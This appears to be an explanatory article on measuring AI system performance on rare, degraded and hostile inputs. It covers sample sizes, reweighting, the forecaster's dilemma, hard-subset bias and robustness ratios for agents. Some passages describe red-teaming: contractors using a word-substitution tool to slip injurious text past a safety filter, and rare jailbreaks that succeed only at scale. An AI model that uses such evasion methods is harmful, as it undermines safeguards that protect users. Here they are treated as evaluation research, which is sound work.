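# Measuring how AI systems perform on adverse and rare inputs, and how many test cases the estimates need

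## What is measured, and why an average hides it

Evaluators usually test an AI system on a test set, a collection of inputs with known right answers or a rule for judging the answers. They run the system on every input and publish the share of successes, called the accuracy. Accuracy is an average, and it describes a system well as long as the inputs resemble one another. Often some inputs differ from the rest, as when a camera faces low sun, a patient has a disease that few doctors ever see, or a user writes a message solely to make a chatbot misbehave. Such inputs are *adverse*, meaning hard, unusual, degraded or deliberately hostile, by a definition that the evaluator fixes before testing the system. Measuring performance on them differs from measuring the average, and it is difficult largely because there are so few of them.

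### Three kinds of adverse input

Some inputs are inherently hard because circumstances have removed information or made the answer difficult to work out. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras to see the road, and glare, fog or dust degrades their images. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA moved the case to a deeper stage of investigation in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A failure rate cannot be calculated from these nine crashes alone, because it also requires the number of drives through glare or fog that ended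 well. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to an undercount of the crashes.

Other inputs are rare without being hard. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 2 takes no more skill than undoing a shift of 13, and arguably less, since there is less counting to do. But the shift of 13 is by far the most common one in web text, and in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded it significantly better than the shift of 2. (Frequency does not explain everything here: GPT-4 did better still on shifts of 1 and 3.)

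Rare words do not always lower accuracy by much. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt 67 tests of English grammar made of paired sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. When the researchers replaced common words with ones that typically occur less than once in six million words, the accuracy of seven models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy held up on agreement between words, as in "these dealerships" against "this dealerships". The losses were concentrated in items that depend on knowing how a particular word behaves, such as whether a verb can take an object.

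Rare inputs are often also difficult. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compared four language models on written cases of a common lung disease and of a rare disease, and found much lower and more variable performance on the rare one. The study attributes the gap both to how seldom the disease appears in training data and to the difficulty of combining signs from several organ systems. A single accuracy figure for "rare diseases" cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

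Some adverse inputs come from an opponent who chooses them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. On ordinary test material, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, or fewer than one in a thousand. Its setting was so cautious that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Yet contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions needed only 26 minutes on average to write an injurious passage that got past it. Unlike fog or rare words, an opponent looks for a system's weak spots and reuses what worked, so the share of hostile inputs in last month's traffic is a poor guide to next month's.

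### What the average is made of

The share of inputs in use that are adverse is the *prevalence*. With it, anyone can write overall accuracy as a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = (1 − prevalence) × ordinary accuracy + prevalence × adverse accuracy

Suppose that 1% of inputs are adverse, and that a system gets 99% of ordinary inputs right but only 50% of adverse ones. Overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851, or 98.51%. A buyer who sees that figure is unlikely to guess that the system fails on half of the adverse inputs. If its engineers raise adverse accuracy to 90%, they remove four out of five adverse failures, but overall accuracy rises only to 98.91%, a gain of 0.4 points. Raising ordinary accuracy from 99% to 99.4% would give about the same gain, so a team that judges its progress by overall accuracy has no particular reason to work on the adverse cases.

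An average score depends on the mix of test cases as well as on the system. *BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the safe use of electronic development boards. One model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 69.13% overall. On the underspecified cases, where the right answer is that information is missing, it got 8 of 41 right, or 19.5%. Those cases made up 13.8% of the test, which implies an accuracy of about 77% on everything else. If they had made up 1% of the test, the model would have scored over 76% overall with the same accuracy on each kind of case.

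*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subsets of cases on which a system may do badly. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup of patients with support devices for whom accuracy was 91% but sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system picks out, was 15%. Accuracy was high because the system cleared 98% of the patients without the condition, and these figures imply that only about one patient in twelve had it. Developers can do this calculation only for subsets they have identified, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subsets on which imaging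 systems fail do not always match the patient data developers have.

When the relevant inputs are very rare, even a large improvement on them barely changes the average. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated model gave compliant answers 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. Even if that 14-point gain held for every such message in real use, the average over all messages would rise by only 0.007 points. A random sample of 1,000 messages would most likely contain one such message or none. In May 2026 OpenAI tested a later safeguard, for risk that becomes clear only over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without it in everyday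 chats. That result is reassuring about side effects but is not evidence of whether the safeguard works in the chats it was designed for.

### Counting failures

On each test input the system either fails or does not. If every input has the same probability *p* of failure, and no outcome affects any other, then the number of failures in *n* inputs follows the *binomial distribution*:

$$P(k\ \text{failures}) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

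In the example with 1% prevalence, a random test of 1,000 inputs contains about ten adverse ones. A system that fails on half of adverse inputs will most often fail on five of the ten, but the count will fall anywhere from two to eight in about 98 tests out of 100. The improved system, which fails on a tenth of adverse inputs, will show two or more failures in roughly a quarter of tests. Three failures could therefore easily have come from either system. Counting failures across all 1,000 inputs does not help much, because the expected totals are 15 for the old system and 11 for the new one, and chance alone typically moves such totals by three or four.

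The formula assumes *independence*, meaning that one outcome carries no information about another. This condition is easy to violate when building a test. To get more hostile examples, Ziegler and colleagues had a language model paraphrase hand-written ones, and their training set included 12,514 paraphrases and 1,492 manual examples. This is reasonable for training. In a test built this way, though, a filter that misses one version of a sentence will tend to miss the others, so the effective sample size (the number of independent cases that would give the same precision) is much smaller than the number of examples.

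A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved a result. If a test were repeated many times, the method for computing a 95% interval would give a range containing the true value 95% of the time. For the 8 correct answers in 41 underspecified cases, a standard formula gives a range from about 10% to 34%. For the same model's overall score, on roughly 300 cases, it gives about 64% to 74%. The model is clearly weaker on underspecified cases, but its accuracy on them is much less certain than its overall accuracy. Several formulas exist, and they disagree most when there are few cases. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value if the test cases do not resemble real ones or the scoring is wrong.

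### Which input arrives, and which output comes back

When an image classifier is tested, chance usually affects only which images are selected. Language models also normally draw each output at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They found that this probability is below 1% but not zero for many queries, including some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that a model nearly always refused.

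Two models can have the same 1% average failure rate but fail in different ways. The first always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest. The second has a 1% chance of failing on any query. An evaluator who samples one output per query will see about ten failures per thousand queries from each model and cannot tell them apart. Ten outputs per query are enough to distinguish them, because the first model will still fail on about 1% of queries, while the second will fail at least once on nearly 10%.

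The share of prompts that fail is meaningful only when reported with the number of trials per prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts a prompt as failing if any one of its *N* trials fails. This rule is reasonable where a single bad answer does harm, but the reported share cannot fall as *N* grows, so figures with different *N* are not comparable.

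### Three questions that need different methods

An evaluator may want to know how often the system fails when the input is adverse. This is the *conditional failure rate*. To estimate it, the evaluator collects adverse inputs on purpose, so that a test of a thousand inputs contains a thousand adverse ones instead of ten. OpenAI's set of difficult conversations does this, but the company also selected examples for their high likelihood of drawing bad responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 9% failure rate on that set is therefore not the failure rate on the 0.05% of real messages that show suicidal signs. The weighted sum requires a failure rate measured on adverse inputs as users actually send them.

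Estimating how often the system fails across all use requires a random sample of real traffic, or a prevalence and a conditional failure rate that both describe that traffic. Random sampling takes a lot of labelling when the relevant cases are scarce. In the test by Ziegler and colleagues, labelling 100,033 snippets yielded 2,447 injurious continuations, a rate of 2.4%. At OpenAI's 0.05%, the same effort would yield about fifty cases. Automatic detection takes less labelling but adds errors of its own. At that 0.05% prevalence, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages would raise about twenty false alarms for every true case.

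When a single failure could be catastrophic, testers need to measure performance on the worst input, which they look for by searching. The filter experiment shows how little one can learn about this from the other measurements. The filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations in ordinary material both before training on hostile examples and after three rounds of it. Yet the average time that contractors with the tool needed to beat the filter doubled over that training, from 13 minutes to 26.

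### Why scale matters

At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million gives about one failure a day. A test of a thousand random queries would miss that failure 999 times in 1,000. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, where the same rate would give more than 2,500 failures a day. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, so they forecast the rare failures from the pattern of elicitation probabilities in a small test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of that work, gives the example of a jailbreaking technique that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but succeeds after a million attempts in real use.

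Older safety-critical industries state their targets at this scale. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists tolerable failure rates in aviation from one in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than one image in a hundred. Redundant parts, or a person who can step in, can make a system more reliable than its components, so the classifier need not meet the target alone. If it had to, and it processed ten images a second, even the most lenient aviation rate would allow only about one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of 0.99999997.

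## Defining the adverse condition and collecting the cases

Counting failures in fog requires a definition of fog. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) applied their safety assurance method to a driverless regional train. They consider it generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness. Measurement becomes feasible once engineers name specific conditions, which include fog and heavy rain for the train but usually not for a vehicle inside a factory. A usable definition also needs a quantity and a cut-off, such as "visibility below 200 metres at the nearest weather station". Two people can apply this definition to a recording and agree, without knowing what the system did. "Images in which the track is hard to see" is a much worse definition, because a labeller who has just watched the system miss a signal will probably decide that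 the track is hard to see.

### Four sources of cases

The most direct way to collect cases is to take a slice of natural data, keeping the ordinary operating records that meet the definition. If the records are a fair sample of use, the share of failures in the slice estimates the conditional failure rate, and the slice's share of all the records estimates the prevalence of the condition. A slice yields few cases when the condition is rare. It also cannot establish that the condition caused the failures. Foggy drives, for example, may happen mostly at dawn, when poor light could also cause failures.

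Evaluators can instead create the condition, by painting artificial fog into clear images or cutting off a sensor's signal. They can then measure the alteration's effect by comparing failures on the altered inputs with failures on the originals. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that each test case for forecasting systems should specify the injected fault, its parameters and a difficulty level. An evaluator could then report error as a function of how long a sensor was down, for example. The three authors also object to the usual practice of adding random noise independently to each reading, which does not resemble events like the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor outages occurred together. Theirs is a position paper, but the objection seems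 right. Even with realistic faults, the test shows only how an outage of a given length affects the forecasts, and evaluators need other data to estimate how many such outages will occur next winter.

A simulator can generate whole scenarios, including ones that are too dangerous to stage or too rare to collect on the road. Because it can generate any number of them, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate very precisely for the simulator's own mix of scenarios. The failure rate on the road may differ if that mix doesn't match real driving or the simulation is inaccurate. Schnitzer and colleagues list synthetic data as a separate safety concern because a system trained on it may not perform as expected in operation. Results from tests on synthetic data may also fail to carry over to operation. The evaluator can check for this by recreating some real cases in the simulator and seeing whether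 the system fails on the same ones.

The remaining source is a search for failures. Testers vary inputs until something breaks, collect complaints, or hire people to attack the system (testing against attackers who adapt to its defences requires separate methods). A single genuine failure proves that the failure can happen, which may be all an engineer needs to start fixing it. But a collection of failures doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose a company has received 40 complaints about dangerous advice. There could have been about 80 such answers if half of the affected users complain, or about 8,000 if one in 200 does. To estimate the rate, the company needs to know the total number of answers and how likely a failure was to be reported.

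### Enrichment and reweighting

When evaluators control the selection themselves, they do know those chances. *Enrichment* means deliberately oversampling adverse cases. To recover the failure rate in the original data, the evaluator counts each sampled failure as 1/π failures, where π is the probability with which that input entered the sample:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{f_i}{\pi_i}$$

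Here *N* is the number of inputs in the original data, and *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

In a log of 1,000,000 camera images, a visibility sensor flags 10,000 as foggy. An evaluator draws 500 flagged images at random, so that each has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and 500 of the other 990,000, each with a 1 in 1,980 chance. The system fails on 100 of the flagged images and 5 of the others. The raw failure rate, 105 in 1,000 or 10.5%, applies only to this sample. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its image's chance of selection gives an estimated 100 × 20 + 5 × 1,980 = 11,900 failures in the full log, or 1.19%. For flagged images alone, the estimate is 100 in 500, or 20%.

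The five failures in clear weather make up 9,900 of the 11,900. One more clear-weather failure would have raised the total by 1,980, about as much as all 100 failures in fog contribute together. This design estimates the overall rate a little less precisely than a plain random sample of 1,000 images would, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.44 percentage points rather than 0.34. It estimates the failure rate in fog more precisely, because a random sample would have contained only about ten foggy images. Enrichment therefore suits an evaluator who wants the conditional failure rate, but anyone who also wants the overall rate should devote more of the labelling to ordinary cases. Importance sampling, a method for estimating failure rates too low to measure by counting failures, uses the same weighting.

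Weighting cannot correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected. If the evaluator had drawn only flagged images, the total would omit the failures in clear weather.

### Rare reports about medicines

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, depends on finding a few relevant reports among a great many others. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) drew lessons from three systems in this field. One uses rules to retrieve reports about pregnancy, another detects duplicate reports, and the third uses a language model to remove people's names from text. They warn of two ways a test set can make such systems look better than they are.

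A test set enriched with rare cases has an unrealistic balance between relevant and irrelevant reports. For example, suppose a classifier finds 90% of pregnancy reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test set with 1,000 reports of each kind, it flags 900 pregnancy reports and 10 others, so its *precision*, the share of flagged reports that are relevant, is 98.9%. If the same classifier were run on a million reports and only one in 1,000 concerned pregnancy, it would flag 900 reports correctly and 9,990 wrongly, and its precision would be 8.3%. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) also points out that precision falls with prevalence. Precision measured on an enriched test set therefore doesn't apply to real use unless it is reweighted to match the real prevalence.

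The other is a lack of difficult positive controls, meaning relevant cases that are hard to recognise. A report that mentions only the week of gestation is harder to find than one that contains the word "pregnant". Similarly, a system that removes names has more difficulty with a surname that is also an ordinary word. If the evaluators had collected their pregnancy reports by searching for "pregnant", a rule that searched for the same word would find all of them. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the difficult reports had no chance of selection. The evaluators would have to read a random sample of the reports that the search did not return, which is tedious when nearly all of them are irrelevant.

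Noren and colleagues recommend examining individual cases in a structured way, in addition to computing statistics. This makes sense when there are few hard positives, because a reader can notice that every missed report has the same form long before there are enough cases to show it statistically.

### The forecaster's dilemma

An evaluator who fixes a cut-off in advance can still go wrong if the condition depends on something known only after the prediction. Suppose a river floods on 10 days in 1,000, and the town scores its forecasters on flood days only. A forecaster who predicts a flood with certainty every morning gets a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem, in which skilled forecasters who report honestly are bound to look bad when the public judges them only after disasters.

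The damage shows up in the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 for a flood and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. Suppose a careful forecaster says 50% on 20 days, ten of which bring a flood, and 0% on all the others. Her average score on flood days is 0.25, worse than the alarmist's perfect 0, but over all 1,000 days she averages 0.005 and the alarmist averages 0.99.

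A less crude strategy can also benefit a forecaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The ideal forecast is the predictable part. An "extremist" forecaster adds 2.5 to it and has a mean squared error of 6.96 over all observations, against 0.67 for the ideal forecast. On the highest 5% of observations, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Much of the height of very high observations comes from the unpredictable part, so the ideal forecast tends to be too low for them. When the observation is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

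Evaluators of AI systems do something similar when they test a detector only on true cases. This is not a problem if a second figure covers the other cases. For the filter of Ziegler and colleagues, that figure was the share of harmless text rejected.

One way to avoid the dilemma is to condition on something known when the forecast is issued. The town could score its forecasters on days when the river stood above a certain mark the evening before, or group the days by the forecast itself. Days when a forecaster wrongly predicted a flood then stay in the count.

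The other is to keep every day and change the score. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* is proper and looks only at levels above a chosen threshold *t*:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the river stays at or below level *z*, *y* is the level it reached, and the indicator is 1 if *y* was at or below *z* and 0 if not. For each level above the threshold, the integrand is a Brier score for whether the river would exceed that level, and the integral adds up these scores. On a dry day the indicator is 1 at every level above the threshold, so any probability the forecaster placed there makes their score worse, which now happens to the alarmist on 990 days out of 1,000.

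This score needs a full probability distribution, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that consist of a single number. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) provided one by splitting ordinary scores, such as the squared error, into parts that each concentrate on one region of outcomes.

### AI weather models on record days

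The dilemma has shaped a current dispute about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts only where a record was broken, and concluded that AI models predict record heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models. They set the record thresholds in advance from past weather, but this did not avoid the dilemma, because whether a given day would break the record was still unknown when the forecast was issued.

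Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, ran the same forecasts through several scores. They compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on land temperatures and winds in 2022. Scored on record events alone, HRES generally came first at every forecast range. Under Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. The counts for heat records explain most of this:

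| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES predicts heat records 50% more often than they happen, so it correctly predicts more of them but also raises more false alarms. The AI models were trained to minimise average error, which pulls their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes and away from records.

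The weighted score does not establish which model is best. If a forecast is one degree above the threshold and the observation one degree below it, the penalty is 3. If they are the other way round, it is 1. A health service that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave has the opposite preference. Taggart's score also still rewards forecasts of the mean, which the AI models learned to produce. To get around this, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) first converts each model's single numbers into the best probability forecasts that those numbers allow, and then applies the threshold-weighted score. On forecasts from 2020, AI models were the most informative in most settings. For the 2022 records, no model won consistently, and a breakdown of the scores suggested that all the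 models held roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, that is, in how far their forecasts need correcting. The conversion uses the test data to correct each model in hindsight, so it measures how useful a model's output could be after correction rather than how useful the raw forecast is.

A comparison is cleaner when both sides issue probability forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts for heat over land in 2022, scoring all days. The physics-based forecasts came from the European centre's ensemble, a set of parallel simulations that give a range of possible weather. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record heat 24% better than the ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast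 in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

The same study contains a small example of the dilemma. After a standard statistical correction, the physics ensemble tied with the AI models if only missed records are counted, missing just 9% to 16% outright. But the corrected ensemble overpredicted records (about 72 occurred for every 100 its forecasts implied), and it still did worse than the AI models on the proper scores.

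These results cover one year and one kind of extreme. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) used threshold-weighted scores to assess how well models predicted heavy rain in the United States over 32 months. When each model's forecast drew on an area of nearly the same size around the weather station, a high-resolution physics model beat the AI model GraphCast on extremes only at short lead times. The ranking also depended on the size of that area.

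### Hard subsets chosen by past failures

Defining the adverse condition by the system's own results can also bias the test. Teams often build a "hard" test set from the cases an existing model got wrong, then compare that model with a new one. This comparison favors the new model even if the two are equally good.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are hard and the other 900 are easy. The old and new models each have an 80% chance of failing on a hard input and a 5% chance on an easy one, and their failures are independent given the input's difficulty. The old model fails on about 80 hard inputs and 45 easy ones, and these 125 become the hard set. By construction, its failure rate there is 100%. The new model will fail on about 80 × 0.80 + 45 × 0.05 ≈ 66 of them, or 53%, and will appear to have cut failures nearly in half. But the old model would also fail on about 53% of fresh inputs with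 the same mix of hard and easy. This is *regression to the mean*: inputs chosen because a model failed on them reflect bad luck as well as difficulty, and the bad luck does not repeat. The hard set is still harder than the full set of inputs, since 53% is far above the old model's overall failure rate of 12.5%.

A hard set is therefore fair only if whatever selects the inputs takes no part in the comparison. The evaluator can use inputs that a third model fails on, or look for a feature the failures share, define the condition by that feature, and collect new cases that have it. If a language model samples its outputs at random, the evaluator can select inputs using one run and score the model on them using a second.

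Selecting a model for its success on a few cases produces the reverse error, an overestimate of its performance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) examined methods for correcting models that rely on misleading cues, with very few minority cases available for choosing among the corrected versions. Scores on those cases significantly overestimated performance on the test data and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. According to the study, an extensive search may turn up a model that gets two minority samples right by chance. Even a small search can do so, because a model that guesses between two classes gets both samples right one time in four, and at least one of 20 such models almost certainly will.

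### Searching for subsets where the average misleads

Researchers can still use results to search for a condition if the design guards against this kind of luck. Models that do best on data like their training data often also do best on data from elsewhere, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, suspected that the pattern comes partly from averaging over dissimilar cases. Their method, OODSelect (for "out of distribution"), looks for a large subset of the new data on which better models do worse.

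They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on held-back data of the same kind. Next they record which models get each new example right. Then they search for a subset of *S* examples that makes the correlation between the two accuracies, taken across models, as low as possible. Trying every subset is out of the question, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights **s** step by step to minimise

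$$\text{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{OOD}}\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl(S-\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert_1\bigr)^2$$

The first term is the correlation between accuracy on familiar, in-distribution (ID) data and accuracy on the weighted new data. The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ sets how strongly.

The chest X-ray analysis used 1,800 models, trained on four collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). Performance on the remaining 23% must therefore have risen steeply enough from weaker to stronger models to hide a decline on the majority. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The images left out of the subset resembled the training data and included bobcats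 centred in the frame in daylight, while those selected included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. Not every dataset has a large subset of this kind. For sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images.

Two controls make it unlikely that the method just collects difficult or mislabelled examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues also computed the final correlations on models they had not used to choose the subset, so no model was evaluated on examples chosen using its own errors. However, these models were trained on the same data as the others and probably behave like them in many ways.

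MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's own account of the work, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support only a weaker claim, that the better models tend to do worse on those subsets. The 55,000 X-rays do not yet amount to an adverse condition, because picking them out took the results of hundreds of models, and a hospital cannot tell whether its next patient belongs with them. Models with better overall performance also did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. This finding is more useful because a radiologist can identify such patients without running any model, so a hospital could collect new X-rays of them and measure the failure rate.

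## Choosing a metric for performance under adverse conditions

Once the adverse cases are in hand, the evaluator has to reduce the results to a number, and two reasonable numbers can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. The simplest is *accuracy within the condition*, which equals 1 minus the conditional failure rate:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\text{adverse inputs the system gets right}}{\text{all adverse inputs tested}}$$

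Accuracy in fog is the figure that matters to someone already driving in fog. It doesn't show whether fog causes the errors, since a system that reads 76% of road signs correctly in fog might read only 77% correctly in clear weather. It also counts a misread parking sign and a missed stop sign as equal failures.

### Drops and ratios

To isolate the effect of the condition, evaluators compare adverse accuracy with ordinary accuracy, either by subtraction or by division:

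$$\text{drop}=\text{Acc}_{\text{ord}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{adv}}\qquad\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ord}}}$$

Both work best when the adverse inputs are altered copies of the ordinary ones.

A system can have a smaller drop in accuracy on adverse inputs, and a higher ratio of adverse to ordinary accuracy, yet still make more errors. Suppose system A gets 95% of ordinary inputs right and 76% of adverse ones, while system B gets 70% and 63%. A drops by 19 points and has a ratio of 0.80, while B drops by 7 points and has a ratio of 0.90. Both measures favor B, but B fails on 37 of every 100 adverse inputs and A on only 24. A is also more accurate on ordinary inputs, so it makes fewer errors than B however common adverse inputs are, and is the better choice for these conditions.

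The ratio makes B look better than it is because B was already failing on many inputs that the adverse condition might otherwise have made it fail. In the extreme case, a program that ignores its input and guesses has a ratio of about 1, because nothing can make its guesses worse. Ratios of failure rates instead exaggerate the harm to A. A's failure rate rises almost fivefold, from 5% to 24%, while B's rises only from 30% to 37%, even though A fails less often than B in both conditions.

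The ratio is more useful as a warning about conditions harsher than the ones tested. If every further step in severity multiplied each system's accuracy by that system's ratio, A would still lead after two steps, by 61% to 57%, but B would lead after three, by 51% to 49%. Real systems may not follow this pattern, so an evaluator who expects conditions that severe should compare accuracies measured at that severity.

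### Comparing two drops

Some evaluators compare the damage from one adverse condition across two settings. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, looked at whether attacks on credit-scoring models do more harm in a turbulent economy. The study sorted consumer loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. This gave 166,027 loans from calm periods (VIX below 15) and 100,976 from stressed ones (above 20). Baviskar trained a separate model on each group and then altered the data of 2,000 test loans per group, within a fixed limit, to push the model into errors. The *Risk Amplification Factor* (RAF) is one drop divided by the other:

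$$\text{RAF}=\frac{\Delta\text{AUROC}_{\text{stress}}}{\Delta\text{AUROC}_{\text{calm}}}$$

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The attack lowered it from 1.0000 to 0.9123 under stress and from 1.0000 to 0.9554 in calm conditions, so the drop was larger under stress by a factor of 0.0877 / 0.0446 = 1.97. Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles the impact of the attack.

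By other metrics from the same experiment, however, the attack did slightly less damage under stress than in calm. Accuracy fell by 38.2 points under stress and by 40.5 in calm, a factor of 0.94. The attack raised the expected loss per loan by $320 under stress and $334 in calm, a factor of 0.96. AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, while accuracy and expected loss also depend on their size. An attack that pushes most scores up together can therefore greatly reduce accuracy while leaving AUROC almost unchanged.

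The study's perfect AUROC is also implausible for consumer credit. Such a score usually means that some input reveals the outcome, although Baviskar attributes it to highly separable features. The two models were trained on different loans, so the difference could come from the models rather than the economy. Some of the study's error rates are also inconsistent with its definitions. If 17.4% of borrowers default and a lender flags only the riskiest 10% of loans, it must miss at least 42% of the defaulters, but the study reports 2.9%. The formula may still be useful elsewhere, provided that the calm drop, its denominator, is well above zero. If that drop and its chance error are both half a point, the factor could take almost any value.

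### Agents with broken tools and reworded instructions

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, so its adverse conditions include tools that break. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They measured robustness with three accuracy ratios, each clamped so that it cannot exceed 1:

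$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{condition}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

Acc₀ is accuracy under normal conditions. For *fault robustness*, the researchers injected errors into API calls, authentication and tool calls with a probability of 0.2. For *environment robustness*, they changed the names and formats of the tools' input and output data, such as a database's date format. For *prompt robustness*, they had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times as a hurried user might write it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but with all the information kept.

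The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

Most models scored close to 1 on fault and environment robustness. Prompt robustness varied considerably between models and was modestly better in the newest ones. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but can fail when a request is rephrased. One possible reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal. None of the three ratios varied systematically with the difficulty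 of the GAIA tasks.

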